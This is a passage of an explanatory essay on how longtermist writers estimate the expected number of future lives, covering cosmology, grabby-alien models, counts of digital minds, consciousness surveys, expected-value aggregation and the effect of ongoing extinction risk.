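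This boundary is shrinking. About three galaxies move permanently out of reach each year, and in about 150 billion years only our own Local Group will be left. The yearly loss is only about one part in five billion of the total, so Ord concluded that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of setting out at all by even that fraction. By his figures, waiting a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and spending a decade making a dangerous technology safer would lose about two billionths.

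### What if dark energy is weakening?

The figure of 16.5 billion light years depends on the behavior of dark energy, the unknown component of the universe that makes its expansion accelerate. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. Ord used the standard model, in which dark energy never changes and w is exactly −1. He noted that if w is anywhere between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies is within reach. If w is above −1/3, light could eventually reach any galaxy. If w is below −1, the expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms at a definite time in the future.

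Recent measurements suggest that dark energy is getting weaker. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, released an analysis of its first three years of data in March 2025. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) summarises the strength of the evidence. Combined with measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the DESI data favour changing dark energy at 3.1σ. If dark energy were constant, a result that strong would occur by chance about once in 500 times. Adding observations of exploding stars gives 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue. Physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery.

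The main reason for doubt is that the catalogues differ. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), a review, concludes that some combinations of data considerably weaken the evidence for changing dark energy. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports that a newer catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars also points to such change. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans as very convinced by the DESI result and George Efstathiou as confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. The European space telescope Euclid should provide a separate test, but the cosmology blogger telescoper (2026), in *Euclid DR1-Foundation*, expects no official results from it before mid-2027.

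If the weakening is real, it could raise or lower N. If dark energy faded until the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no upper limit on the number of reachable galaxies. Ord doubted that this would make N infinite, since most matter may have decayed by the time anyone reached the most distant places. Schilling also describes a remote possibility that gravity eventually takes over and the universe collapses. If that happened soon enough, it would cut off the later part of the intergalactic total. The Solar System estimate depends only on the next five billion years being uneventful, and these data give no reason to doubt that. For now, the uncertainty about dark energy is much smaller than the uncertainty about how many people would live around each star.

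### What if someone else gets there first?

If people can settle other galaxies, other civilisations can too. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. We see no sign of any. Either civilisations like ours are extremely rare, or something usually stops them from expanding. The second explanation would weaken every estimate that assumes people settle beyond the Solar System.

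Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, proposed a third possibility, in which expanding civilisations are common but far away. Suppose that life has to pass n very unlikely steps before it becomes intelligent. The chance that it has passed them all by time t then grows as t^n. With n = 6, their middle estimate, a planet that lasts twice as long is 64 times as likely to succeed. Since many small stars will burn for trillions of years, nearly all intelligent life should appear long after today. They explain our early arrival by proposing that "grabby" civilisations set a deadline. These civilisations spread quickly, visibly change the regions they take, and leave no room there for newcomers, so a species like ours can only appear before they arrive.

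The grabby civilisations model estimates how often civilisations that expand through space arise by treating humanity's date as typical for their origin. Its high expansion speed is based on the fact that we don't see them, because slower expansion would leave large, visible regions in our sky. On this model, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

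If humanity became one of these civilisations, it would get between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies instead of up to 20 billion. At 1.5 × 10^38 lives per galaxy, those galaxies could support between 1.5 × 10^43 and 4.5 × 10^45 lives. That is about 700 to 200,000 times fewer than if the reachable universe had no other civilisations.

The model can also change how much would be lost if humanity died out, because the neighbours would keep expanding and take the galaxies we would have settled. Someone who thinks alien lives matter as much as human ones would count as lost only the lives that could have existed before the neighbours arrived. A delay of 200 million years wastes about 3 per cent of a galaxy's starlight, and a delay of two billion years almost 30 per cent. Any further loss would depend on whether our descendants would have lived better lives than the aliens. Someone who gives alien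 lives no weight would still count as lost all the lives humanity could have had in its share of the galaxies.

Hanson and his co-authors fitted their model to very little data, and the date humanity appeared is a single observation. Their inference from the empty sky is also open to question. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that self-running machines could spread through space without the huge energy projects that astronomers would notice. On this view, an empty sky makes conspicuous civilisations unlikely but is little evidence against inconspicuous ones. Ord described how even an ambitious civilisation could hide by delaying any visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer reach anyone in time to matter. Its neighbours would find out about it only when it reached their own galaxies.

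## How many digital minds could there be, and how are they counted?

The number of digital minds a star could support depends on how much computing or power each one uses. Bostrom divided the computing power a civilisation could build by the amount needed to simulate a human brain. Newberry divided the available energy by the power a brain runs on. For the same star, Bostrom's most recent inputs give about a million times as many minds as Newberry's.

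### Counting by computation

Engineers measure a computer's speed in operations, or elementary steps of calculation, per second. The number of minds that can run at once is

minds = stars × operations per second per star ÷ operations per second per mind

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many digital minds the Virgo Supercluster, with its 10^13 stars, could support. He used an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and assumed that a human brain performs about 10^17. Each star could then run 10^25 minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for 100 years, that makes 10^38 lives per century. He thought that simulating the minds' surroundings would add little to the computation required. Another writer had put the figure at 10^46 lives per century, but Bostrom set that aside because no known technology comes close to using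 energy so completely.

The 2003 figure is the number of lives lost if settling the stars is delayed by a century, while the 2013 figure is a total for the whole reachable future. For the later figure, Bostrom kept the 10^25 minds per star and assumed about 10^19 stars that shine for five billion years on average. That gives 5 × 10^53 life-years, which rounds to his 10^54, or 10^52 lives.

*Cosmic endowment*, on the website Arbital, similarly multiplies 4 × 10^20 stars by one billion years and by 10^25 minds per star, which also gives about 10^54. It estimates the computation a brain needs from 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per synapse per second. These multiply to 10^16 operations per second, which would allow 10^26 minds per star, so Arbital's total is ten times lower than its own inputs imply. Arbital also doubts that 100 operations per second could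 faithfully simulate a synapse, and calls the whole calculation "extreme handwaving".

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumed much better computers, which could perform 10^47 operations per second using the power of a star like the Sun. With 10^20 stars, each shining for 10^18 seconds, the total is 10^85 operations. He raised his estimate of the computation needed to emulate a brain to 10^18 operations per second, so a 100-year life takes roughly 10^27 operations. Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives.

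| Bostrom's inputs | 2003 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | about 10^19 | about 10^20 |
| Operations per second per star | 10^42 | 10^42 | 10^47 |
| Operations per second per mind | 10^17 | 10^17 | 10^18 |
| Duration | a century | 5 billion years | 30 billion years |
| Lives | 10^38 | 10^52 | 10^58 |

The 2013 estimate uses a million times as many stars as the 2003 estimate, and a duration of 50 million centuries instead of one. Most of the increase from 2013 to 2014 comes from assuming computers that are 100,000 times faster.

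The faster computers in Bostrom's 2014 estimate would run close to a physical limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The Sun's output of 4 × 10^26 watts could power about 10^47 erasures per second, which is Bostrom's figure. The estimate assumes that engineers will build conventional computers with nearly the maximum efficiency this limit allows, and wrap them around almost every star within reach.

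### Counting by energy

Newberry assumed only that computers could turn energy into conscious life as efficiently as the brain, which uses about 20 watts. He estimated that Earth could support 140 trillion digital minds if they used 1 per cent of the available sunlight.

The figures in his text don't match the calculation in his footnote. In the text, he gives the sunlight reaching the Earth as 1,730 terawatts (trillions of watts) and takes 1 per cent of that, which would support fewer than a trillion minds at 20 watts each. But the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts, so 1,730 is already about 1 per cent of the total. In the footnote, he uses the correct total but divides by 12 watts instead of 20. Dividing by 20 gives 85 trillion minds. Both divisors give about 10^14 minds, or 10^18 lives over a million years.

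One per cent of the Sun's output is about 4 × 10^24 watts, enough for 2 × 10^23 minds. Newberry used rounder numbers and got 10^23 minds, or 10^30 lives over the period he assumed. He then scaled this up by the number of stars and galaxies to reach 10^54 lives.

That last total is about 100 times too high, because stars don't hold enough fuel to shine as brightly as the Sun for a trillion years. One per cent of an average star's lifetime output would support about 1.4 × 10^31 lives at 20 watts each, so the stars in eight billion galaxies like ours would support about 10^52 lives, which happens to match Bostrom's 2013 figure.

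The agreement is less surprising than it looks, because Bostrom's 2003 and 2013 figures imply computers about half as efficient as brains. He didn't mention watts per mind in either year, but 10^25 minds sharing the Sun's output would have 40 watts each, about twice what a brain uses. The 2014 computers would run a mind on 0.004 watts.

### How much does going digital add?

Each method implies a ratio of digital to biological lives that the same resources could support. For Earth, Newberry's figure of 1.4 × 10^14 digital minds is about 13,000 times his figure of 11 billion people. He made all the sunlight available to biological people, about 16 million watts each, and gave digital minds 12 watts each from 1 per cent of it. Most of the difference arises because he expected biological people to use very little of the sunlight.

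Bostrom's 2014 totals were 10^58 digital lives and 10^35 biological lives, a ratio of 10^23. Newberry also mentioned this ratio but warned against assuming it holds at every scale. The biological total is for a civilisation that lives only on planets and lasts a billion years, while the digital total is for one whose computers use all of the stars' light for 30 billion years. If people lived in rotating habitats instead, Bostrom's biological total would be 10^43 and the ratio would be only 10^15.

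| Estimate | Minds per Sun-like star | Starlight per mind, in watts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014, biological | 10^8 | 4 × 10^18 |
| Newberry, biological | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^7 |
| Newberry, digital | 10^23 | 4,000 |
| Bostrom, 2003 and 2013, digital | 10^25 | 40 |
| Bostrom, 2014, digital | 10^29 | 0.004 |

The published figures for N span about 48 orders of magnitude, and Bostrom's ratio of digital to biological lives accounts for 23 of them. The ratio is easy to misuse. Newberry estimated 10^27 biological lives in the Solar System. Multiplying that by Bostrom's 10^23 gives 10^50 digital lives, but even the computers Bostrom described in 2014, running on all the Sun's light for as long as Newberry assumed, could support only about 2.5 × 10^36. Multiplying by 10^4 instead gives 10^31, close to Newberry's own digital figure.

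Readers choose the ratio themselves in Newberry's model. In his example of a very sceptical reader, he set it at 10^9. That matches his Milky Way figures, but those figures omit a factor of 100,000, and his own assumptions support a ratio of only about 10^4.

### Would a colder universe allow more?

Bostrom noted that 10^58 could be far too low if computers ran in colder surroundings, because Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit falls with temperature. In 2017, Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed that a civilisation could therefore compute far more by waiting for the universe to cool. Empty space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and will cool to something like 10^-30 degrees as the universe expands. A joule saved until then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used today. The three suggested that we might see no aliens because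 older civilisations could be dormant while they wait. Multiplying Bostrom's total by 10^30 would give 10^88 lives.

Hanson and the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting gains nothing. The proposal assumes that a computer has to dump its waste heat into the cold background of space. They argued that to erase a bit, a computer only needs somewhere to put one bit of disorder, and today's universe has plenty of matter that is far from its most disordered state. A computer can transfer disorder to that matter at any temperature, one bit for each bit it erases. So a civilisation has no reason to wait, and estimates of N should not include the factor of 10^30 for waiting.

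Even given their reply, the total could exceed 10^58, because reversible computers, which erase very little information, could in principle do much more with the same energy. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman derived a limit of about 10^120 operations from the universe's accelerating expansion. At 10^27 operations per life, that would allow 10^93 lives.

### Would the minds be conscious?

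These counts measure something of value only if the minds are conscious. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) about whether and when such minds might be created. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. They were asked to consider only minds that could benefit or be harmed at least about as much as a typical human. The median participant thought it 90 per cent likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent likely that someone will create one. The median probability that one will be created was 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

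The obstacle that participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe happening before digital minds are created. The 73 per cent estimate already allows for that, so the chance of digital minds if humanity survives, which is the relevant figure for N, should be higher. But Caviola and Saad warned that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median estimate for 2040 was 50 per cent among the AI specialists and 15 per cent among the forecasters, although seven people are too few to show much.

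Caviola and Saad then asked participants how fast the population would grow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was that digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years, and as a trillion within ten. A few participants expected much slower growth, so the averages were 89 and 498 years, excluding people who answered "never". One argument for rapid growth was that a mind might need only 10^15 operations per second, a thousand times fewer than Bostrom assumed in 2014.

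Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed a larger group, 582 AI researchers and 838 US adults, and found similar results. According to Caviola and Saad, the median respondent in both groups gave a 50 per cent chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2050. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports medians of 25 to 30 per cent for 2034.

People who study consciousness seem more doubtful. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, who received 247 responses from people they recruited through two consciousness conferences in 2025. When asked which groups have some conscious members, 6 per cent chose current AI systems and 39 per cent chose future ones. The 39 per cent is not directly comparable with a median probability of 90 per cent, because the question had no option for people who were unsure. Someone who thought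 conscious AI was 45 per cent likely might well not have chosen future systems.

Survey wording and the choice of respondents can also raise the estimates. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, a 2026 newsletter on digital minds by Will, Mitch and colleagues, describes a study in which around half of 553 academics from many disciplines attributed some degree of consciousness to current language models. It also reports that the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers an average expert estimate of about 4.5 per cent for current systems to be roughly right.

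The differences between these surveys matter little for an N as large as Bostrom's. If there were only a 1 per cent chance that computers can be conscious, the expected number of digital lives would fall from 10^58 to 10^56. A bigger problem is that Bostrom's calculation applies to emulations, which are simulations of human brains. Participants in the 2025 survey thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be conscious in principle, but expected machine-learning systems to come first. Nobody knows how many operations per second a conscious machine-learning system would need, or whether there is a single answer.

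### Would their lives be good?

Bostrom described the 10^58 emulations as living rich and happy lives. He had argued in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle the stars could probably make lives at least worth living. Such a civilisation might not choose to do so.

Suppose a fraction f of the N minds have lives exactly as bad as the others' are good. The total value is then N × (1 − 2f). If f is 20 per cent, the future is worth 60 per cent as much as the simple count suggests. At 50 per cent the total is zero, and above that, more minds make it worse. An error of 30 percentage points in f could matter more than an error of 20 orders of magnitude in N, because it could change the sign.

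Caviola and Saad asked whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall ten years after the first one was created. Of the 52 people who answered, 20 per cent expected it to be negative. The average rating was 4.4 on a scale where 4 is roughly neutral and 7 is strongly positive. The optimists said that designers could build minds to be happy, that happier minds might work better, and that digital minds might be able to change themselves. The pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools and worried that training might be painful. Most of these reasons concern the first decade, when people and companies are likely to be in charge. Over billions of years, the minds might control their own design. That could remove much of the suffering, or make it permanent if a few minds controlled the rest.

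### What counts as one life?

The computational method counts a life as a fixed amount of computing, enough to simulate 100 years of experience at any speed. A mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would live 100 years in about five weeks and still count as one life. A paused mind uses no computing, so it adds nothing to the total while paused. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin mention in *Digital Minds* that a mind could conceivably fit many lifetimes into a few hours. But some participants in the 2025 survey raised the possibility that welfare depends on clock time. In that case, if minds ran a thousand times faster, the same amount of computing would produce a thousandth of the welfare.

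Digital minds could also live longer than a century. Bostrom's 10^58 lives of 100 years each add up to 10^60 years of experience, which could equally belong to 10^51 minds that each live for a billion years. Someone who adds up well-being year by year would value both futures equally, but someone who thinks it matters how many different people get to live would value the first much more.

It is hard to say where one mind ends and another begins in current AI systems, because companies run many copies of a single language model at once, each in its own conversation. The newsletter summarises James McIntyre's argument that if such systems are conscious, each independent conversation is probably a separate mind. It also mentions Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's claim that, if AI systems have welfare, people may be ending the lives of up to a billion of them a day. That number only makes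 sense if a mind lasts a much shorter time than a model. If each mind lasted ten minutes, a billion of them would have about 19,000 years of experience in total, equal to only 190 lives of 100 years. But at a billion a day, there would be about three times as many of these minds in a year as all the humans who have ever lived.

One survey participant instead imagined a whole data centre having a single experience. Caviola and Saad could not find a suitable rule for telling minds apart, so they left the matter open and judged that it would probably not affect most answers. This is reasonable for their growth question, because they asked about total capacity for welfare, not the number of minds.

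Copies that do exactly the same thing are harder to count. If a thousand computers run the same happy life with identical experiences, it is unclear whether there are a thousand lives or one life stored a thousand times. Bostrom's assumption that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one suggests a thousand. If identical lives count only once, computing power sets only an upper limit on N, which also depends on how varied the minds are. Copies that start out identical and then have different experiences fall somewhere in between. In another argument the newsletter summarises, Dan Hendrycks treats identity as a matter of degree for AI that can be copied, split or merged. If he is right, there may be no whole number of minds to count.

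Even if the number of minds is agreed, giving each one a value of 1 may be wrong. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss minds with much stronger claims to resources than any human has. If each mind had a thousand times a human's welfare, N would understate the value of the future by a factor of a thousand. Most of the 2025 participants doubted that such minds would matter much within a decade. Some questioned whether "a thousand times a human's welfare" means anything, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see how to compare a digital life with a human one.

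## How are such different scenarios turned into one expected number?

Each estimate for Earth, space or digital minds gives the number of lives in one possible future. To get the single expected number used in the formula, writers multiply each estimate by the probability of that future and add up the results.

### Why the largest scenario sets the result

Suppose someone thinks the most likely future is a million years on Earth and gives humanity only a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the whole Milky Way. These probabilities are invented, but the numbers of lives are published estimates.

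| Future | Lives | Probability | Lives × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fertility and population decline | 3 × 10^10 | 30% | 9 × 10^9 |
| A million years on Earth | 10^14 | 60% | 6 × 10^13 |
| People fill the Solar System | 10^27 | 9.99% | 10^26 |
| People fill the Milky Way | 10^36 | 0.01% | 10^32 |

The expected number is the total, 10^32, and practically all of it comes from the last row. The Solar System contributes a millionth of it. The median is 10^14, so the expected number is 10^18 times the median. Someone with these beliefs is 99.99 per cent sure that the real number will be at most 10^27, which is one hundred-thousandth of the expected number.

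Changing the smaller rows of the table barely affects the total. As Greaves and MacAskill point out, even a 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes it about 100 times larger than if everyone expected ten billion per century for a million years. The total depends mostly on the probability of the largest scenario. If the person in the table lowered their probability for the Milky Way scenario from one in 10,000 to one in ten million, the total would fall to 10^29. Few people could say which of those two probabilities better describes what they believe.

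Greaves and MacAskill avoided this kind of average when they estimated the risk of extinction from a pandemic in the same paper. They combined two earlier estimates that were orders of magnitude apart by taking the geometric mean, which averages the exponents, because an ordinary average "effectively defers to the highest estimate". The probability-weighted geometric mean of the table's values is about 2 × 10^14, close to the median. The formula for the value of reducing risk still needs the ordinary average, so anyone who uses the formula is effectively deferring to the highest estimate of N.

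### Newberry's total

Newberry built a Monte Carlo model, which randomly draws a value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total number of future lives, and averages the totals over many repetitions. He reported an average of about 10^30 lives. He invited readers to enter their own probabilities but did not state the ones he used, and it is hard to find any consistent with what he wrote.

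His Milky Way scenario contains 10^36 lives, so an expected total of 10^30 implies that the scenario has a probability of at most one in a million. His scenario for the affectable universe contains 10^45 biological lives, so its probability can be at most 10^-15, roughly the chance of winning a one-in-30-million lottery twice in a row. Yet he called it overconfident to believe that humanity will never expand beyond the Solar System, and unduly sceptical to believe that travel between galaxies is close to impossible. Someone who gave the affectable universe scenario a 1 per cent chance would get an expected 10^43 lives from that scenario alone.

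The figure of 10^30 equals his estimate for digital minds in the Solar System, so the larger scenarios may have contributed nothing. A simulation can leave them out by chance. If it picks one scenario at random in each of 10,000 repetitions, it has only about a 1 per cent chance of ever picking one with a one-in-a-million probability.

Newberry also gave an example of an "extremely conservative reader", who is certain that humanity will never settle the Milky Way or anywhere beyond it, and gives it one chance in 10,000 of settling the Solar System. This reader expects a fraction f = 10^-12 of humanity's resources to support digital minds, and thinks those minds use resources e = 10^9 times as efficiently as people do. Newberry's method adds the digital lives to the biological ones that remain:

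expected lives = probability × biological lives × (1 − f + f × e)

Since f × e is 0.001, digital minds add only 0.1 per cent. The Solar System contributes 10^-4 × 10^27 × 1.001, or about 10^23 lives, and the Earth's 10^14 is negligible. Newberry gives 10^28, which is 100,000 times too high for these inputs. Even if settling the Solar System were certain, the result would be only 10^27. His linked online model may use inputs that the paper does not state, such as ranges that extend far above his best guesses. A resource fraction of 10^-4 instead of 10^-12 would also produce 10^28, though that may be a coincidence.

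The corrected figure is still a billion times Newberry's figure for the Earth, so his claim that even a sceptic should expect a vast future holds. But it depends on two of the sceptic's beliefs. First, the sceptic gives the Milky Way a chance of exactly zero. A one-in-a-billion chance would contribute 10^27 lives, far more than everything else combined. Second, the sceptic gives a one-in-10,000 chance to people filling the Solar System to capacity, not just living there. If they lived there for billions of years but only replaced themselves, there would be about 3 × 10^17 lives. The same probability would then add 3 × 10^13 expected lives, fewer than the sceptic already expects on Earth.

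Greaves and MacAskill argue for taking space settlement seriously by asking whether you would be more surprised to learn that civilisation had spread across many solar systems or to win the lottery. Most people would probably be less surprised by the settlement, which is a good reason to think it more likely than a lottery win. But that is the probability of *some* settlement, and the largest totals depend on the probability that people fill almost all the available space.

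### What if there is no largest scenario?

Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), argued that the average may not exist. He imagined civilisation spreading into clusters so far apart that the expansion of space cuts them off from one another, so no single disaster could destroy them all. In each period, a cluster has some chance of dying out and some chance of founding another. If founding is at least as likely as dying out, the probability of larger totals falls too slowly for the average to be finite. In his simplified version, a total 100 times as large is only about ten times less likely, so each hundredfold step up contributes about ten times as much to the average as the step before, and the sum grows without limit.

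This would make the expected number of lives infinite. Wilkinson was interested in the value of those lives, which might be good or bad on average. The expected value then has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part, so it is undefined. Adding more modest models of the future does not help, because the expected value of any mixture that gives this model a probability above zero is also undefined.

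On standard cosmology, people can only ever reach a finite amount of matter and energy, which would put a ceiling on the number of lives. Wilkinson's model needs there to be no ceiling, so that every finite total, however large, has some chance of being exceeded. It does not need growth to go on forever, and it gives an infinite total no chance. He thinks we cannot rule out a future without a ceiling, and he treats the creation of new universes as a real possibility. His result therefore depends on giving such a future a probability above zero. He argues that a suitable extension of expected value theory can still rank options.

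### Three estimates and $100

Greaves and MacAskill argued that any reasonable expected number is at least 10^24, and thought that the true figure must be substantially higher, but they did not try to assign a full set of probabilities. A 0.1 per cent chance of biological people filling the Solar System would give 10^24. Their low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of that outcome and no chance of digital minds or settlement beyond the Solar System. Their restricted estimate, 10^14, assumes that all future people will be biological and live on Earth. They included the two smaller figures because they did not want their case to rest entirely on tiny chances of speculative futures.

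Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call 10^16 a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives. They say that about 10^8 of those lives fall in the next 100 years, but that is less than one year's births at the present rate, and the figure for a century is nearer 10^10. Correcting this raises the next century's share of expected lives from one in 100 million to about one in a million, which makes no difference to their argument.

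The table shows how many lives $100 would save in expectation on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions. The column for 10^16 applies the same assumptions to Greaves and Tarsney's figure.

| Use of $100 | Reduction in risk | N = 10^14 | N = 10^16 | N = 10^18 | N = 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | – | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid search | 3 × 10^-19 | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
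| Pandemic preparedness | 2 × 10^-16 | 0.02 | 2 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 10^-12 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The pandemic row assumes that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1 per cent of a one-in-22,000 risk of extinction over the next century.

N multiplies the last three rows equally, so it affects only where bednets rank among them, not their order relative to each other. At 10^14, bednets come second, just ahead of pandemic preparedness. At 10^16 they fall behind it, and by 10^18 they are last. AI safety comes first in every column.

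Bednets are the only option whose value stays the same, because Greaves and MacAskill left out any effects bednets might have on later generations. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, by Alexandrie and Eden, shows what could happen if one includes those effects. It appears alongside Greaves and MacAskill's paper in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). Alexandrie and Eden consider a package that spends about $5,000 on bednets to save a life and $40,000 on productive capital, so that the extra person doesn't lower capital per worker. On their model of fertility, this makes the population permanently larger by one part in eight billion, and so adds the same fraction of all future lives. Each $100 spent on the package therefore adds 275 billion lives at N = 10^24, and about 28 at N = 10^14. The package would rank second to AI safety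 in every column.

Alexandrie and Eden warned against taking the result literally, since it requires their model to hold indefinitely. The model also conflicts with the usual reason for an N as large as 10^24, which is that people might fill the Solar System up to the limit of its energy. If a limit like that eventually determined the population's size, one extra person now would have no lasting effect on it.

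### Does the ranking depend on N or on the probabilities?

The probabilities can matter as much as N, even for asteroids, the easiest of these risks to measure. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) used an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact this century. With 10^14 expected lives, that saves a life for $400, a tenth of the cost with bednets. *The case for strong longtermism* also uses 10^14, but its asteroid search costs more than $3 million per life, which makes bednets cheaper. Part of the reason is that astronomers had found most of the large asteroids by then, so the remaining risk was much smaller. The second calculation uses a one-in-150-million chance of an impact, a 1 per cent chance that the impact would cause extinction, and a 5 per cent chance of preventing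 that. The cost per life differs by a factor of more than 8,000, although N is the same.

There is much less evidence for the AI row. For the 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, Greaves and MacAskill could point to surveys of experts, whose estimates were between 1 and 10 per cent. They had no similar evidence that spending $1 billion would remove one hundredth of that risk, and presented this as their own estimate. With Thornley, they supposed that the same reduction would cost £1 billion, which is more than $1 billion.

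The estimate also applies only to additional spending at a time when few people were funding the work. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that the only major foundation focusing on advanced AI spent less than $30 million a year on it. They called this neglect crucial to their argument, and were not sure their conclusion would hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best projects of this kind. Greaves and Tarsney think that, even if the standard argument is right, further spending could do less good than near-term spending once about 2 per cent of world income goes to reducing such risks.

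Even so, when N is large, the AI row could greatly overstate the effect of spending and keep its rank. At N = 10^14, it would still match bednets if $1 billion averted only one catastrophe in 400,000. At N = 10^24, it would still match them if the effect were 40 trillion times smaller than assumed.

It does not protect against mistakes about the direction of the effect. Safety work might do harm, for example by making a dangerous system look safe enough to release. Suppose there is a 51 per cent chance that the $1 billion averts one catastrophe in 100 and a 49 per cent chance that it causes as many. The expected benefit per $100 is then 2 per cent of the figure in the table, or two lives at N = 10^14, which is still far better than bednets. If the two chances were swapped, the expected loss per $100 would be two lives at N = 10^14 and 20 billion at N = 10^24. Getting the direction right matters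 more as N grows, but the direction depends on small differences between probabilities that nobody can measure.

### Does averting extinction make the largest futures more likely?

Multiplying a reduction in risk by the expected number also assumes that, if extinction is prevented, humanity has the average chance of reaching each possible future. The online essay *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* disputes this, arguing that preventing extinction probably leads mostly to worlds only slightly better than extinction, and need not make the astronomically large ones much more likely.

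With the invented beliefs above, a reduction in risk of 10^-12 is worth 10^20 lives if the survivors have the usual one-in-10,000 chance of filling the Milky Way, but 100 lives if they are certain to stay on Earth for a million years.

Which is closer to the truth probably depends on the danger. If astronomers deflect an asteroid, the world afterwards is much like one that the asteroid would have missed anyway, so it's reasonable to assume its people have the usual chance of a long future. A world that narrowly avoids a catastrophe from AI still has the technology and the rivalries that nearly caused it. Unless the near miss makes people much more careful, they may be less likely than average to survive long enough to settle a galaxy.

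## How much does continuing risk shrink the number?

Humanity can last a million years on Earth, or settle the galaxy, only if it survives every century until then. Multiplying the lives in a century by the number of centuries leaves out the chance that humanity dies out earlier. Thorstad argues that this omission inflates most published values of N and matters most for people who think existential risk is high.

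### One century's risk and a billion years' risk

Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is r in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, and the chance of surviving T centuries is (1 − r)^T. The cumulative risk, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time, is 1 − (1 − r)^T. If r is 1 per cent, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years.

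Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by 10^-8 is worth 100 million lives has to be about cumulative risk, because only a reduction in cumulative risk secures all 10^16 lives. If an action adds 10^-8 to humanity's chance of lasting ten million centuries, that chance must then be at least 10^-8. A constant risk per century, r, can therefore be at most 1.8 × 10^-6, the solution to (1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8 (Thorstad prints 1.6 × 10^-6). Ord's estimate of the risk up to 2100 is one in six, about 100,000 times higher.

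Two in a million is the average risk that has to hold for a billion years, not the reduction that the action itself must cause. If later centuries will be extremely safe anyway, a very small improvement this century could be enough. So Bostrom's claim can be true, but only if somebody keeps the risk that low. Thorstad doubts that people today have much influence over this. If our generation runs a 10 per cent risk and the target is an average of one in a million, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to make up for it. Each of them would bear the burden of its own caution, while nearly all of the benefit would go to others.

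### Expected lives under a constant risk

To get the expected number of future lives, one weights each century's lives by the chance that humanity gets through that century. With v lives in each century, this is

expected lives = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + …

This is a geometric series in which each term is 1 − r times the one before, so

expected lives = v(1 − r)/r.

Assuming ten billion lives a century on Earth, Thorstad calculates 4 × 10^10 expected lives if the risk per century is 20 per cent, 10^12 if it is 1 per cent and 10^13 if it is 0.1 per cent. He gets the same results whether the Earth stays habitable for Newberry's million years or MacAskill's 500 million, although simply multiplying lives per century by the number of centuries would make the second total 500 times larger. An expected 10^14 lives requires a risk of about one in 10,000 per century. Ord estimates that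 natural dangers alone pose this much risk, so anyone who uses 10^14 as an expected number is assuming that, in the long run, people will add almost nothing to the risks from nature.

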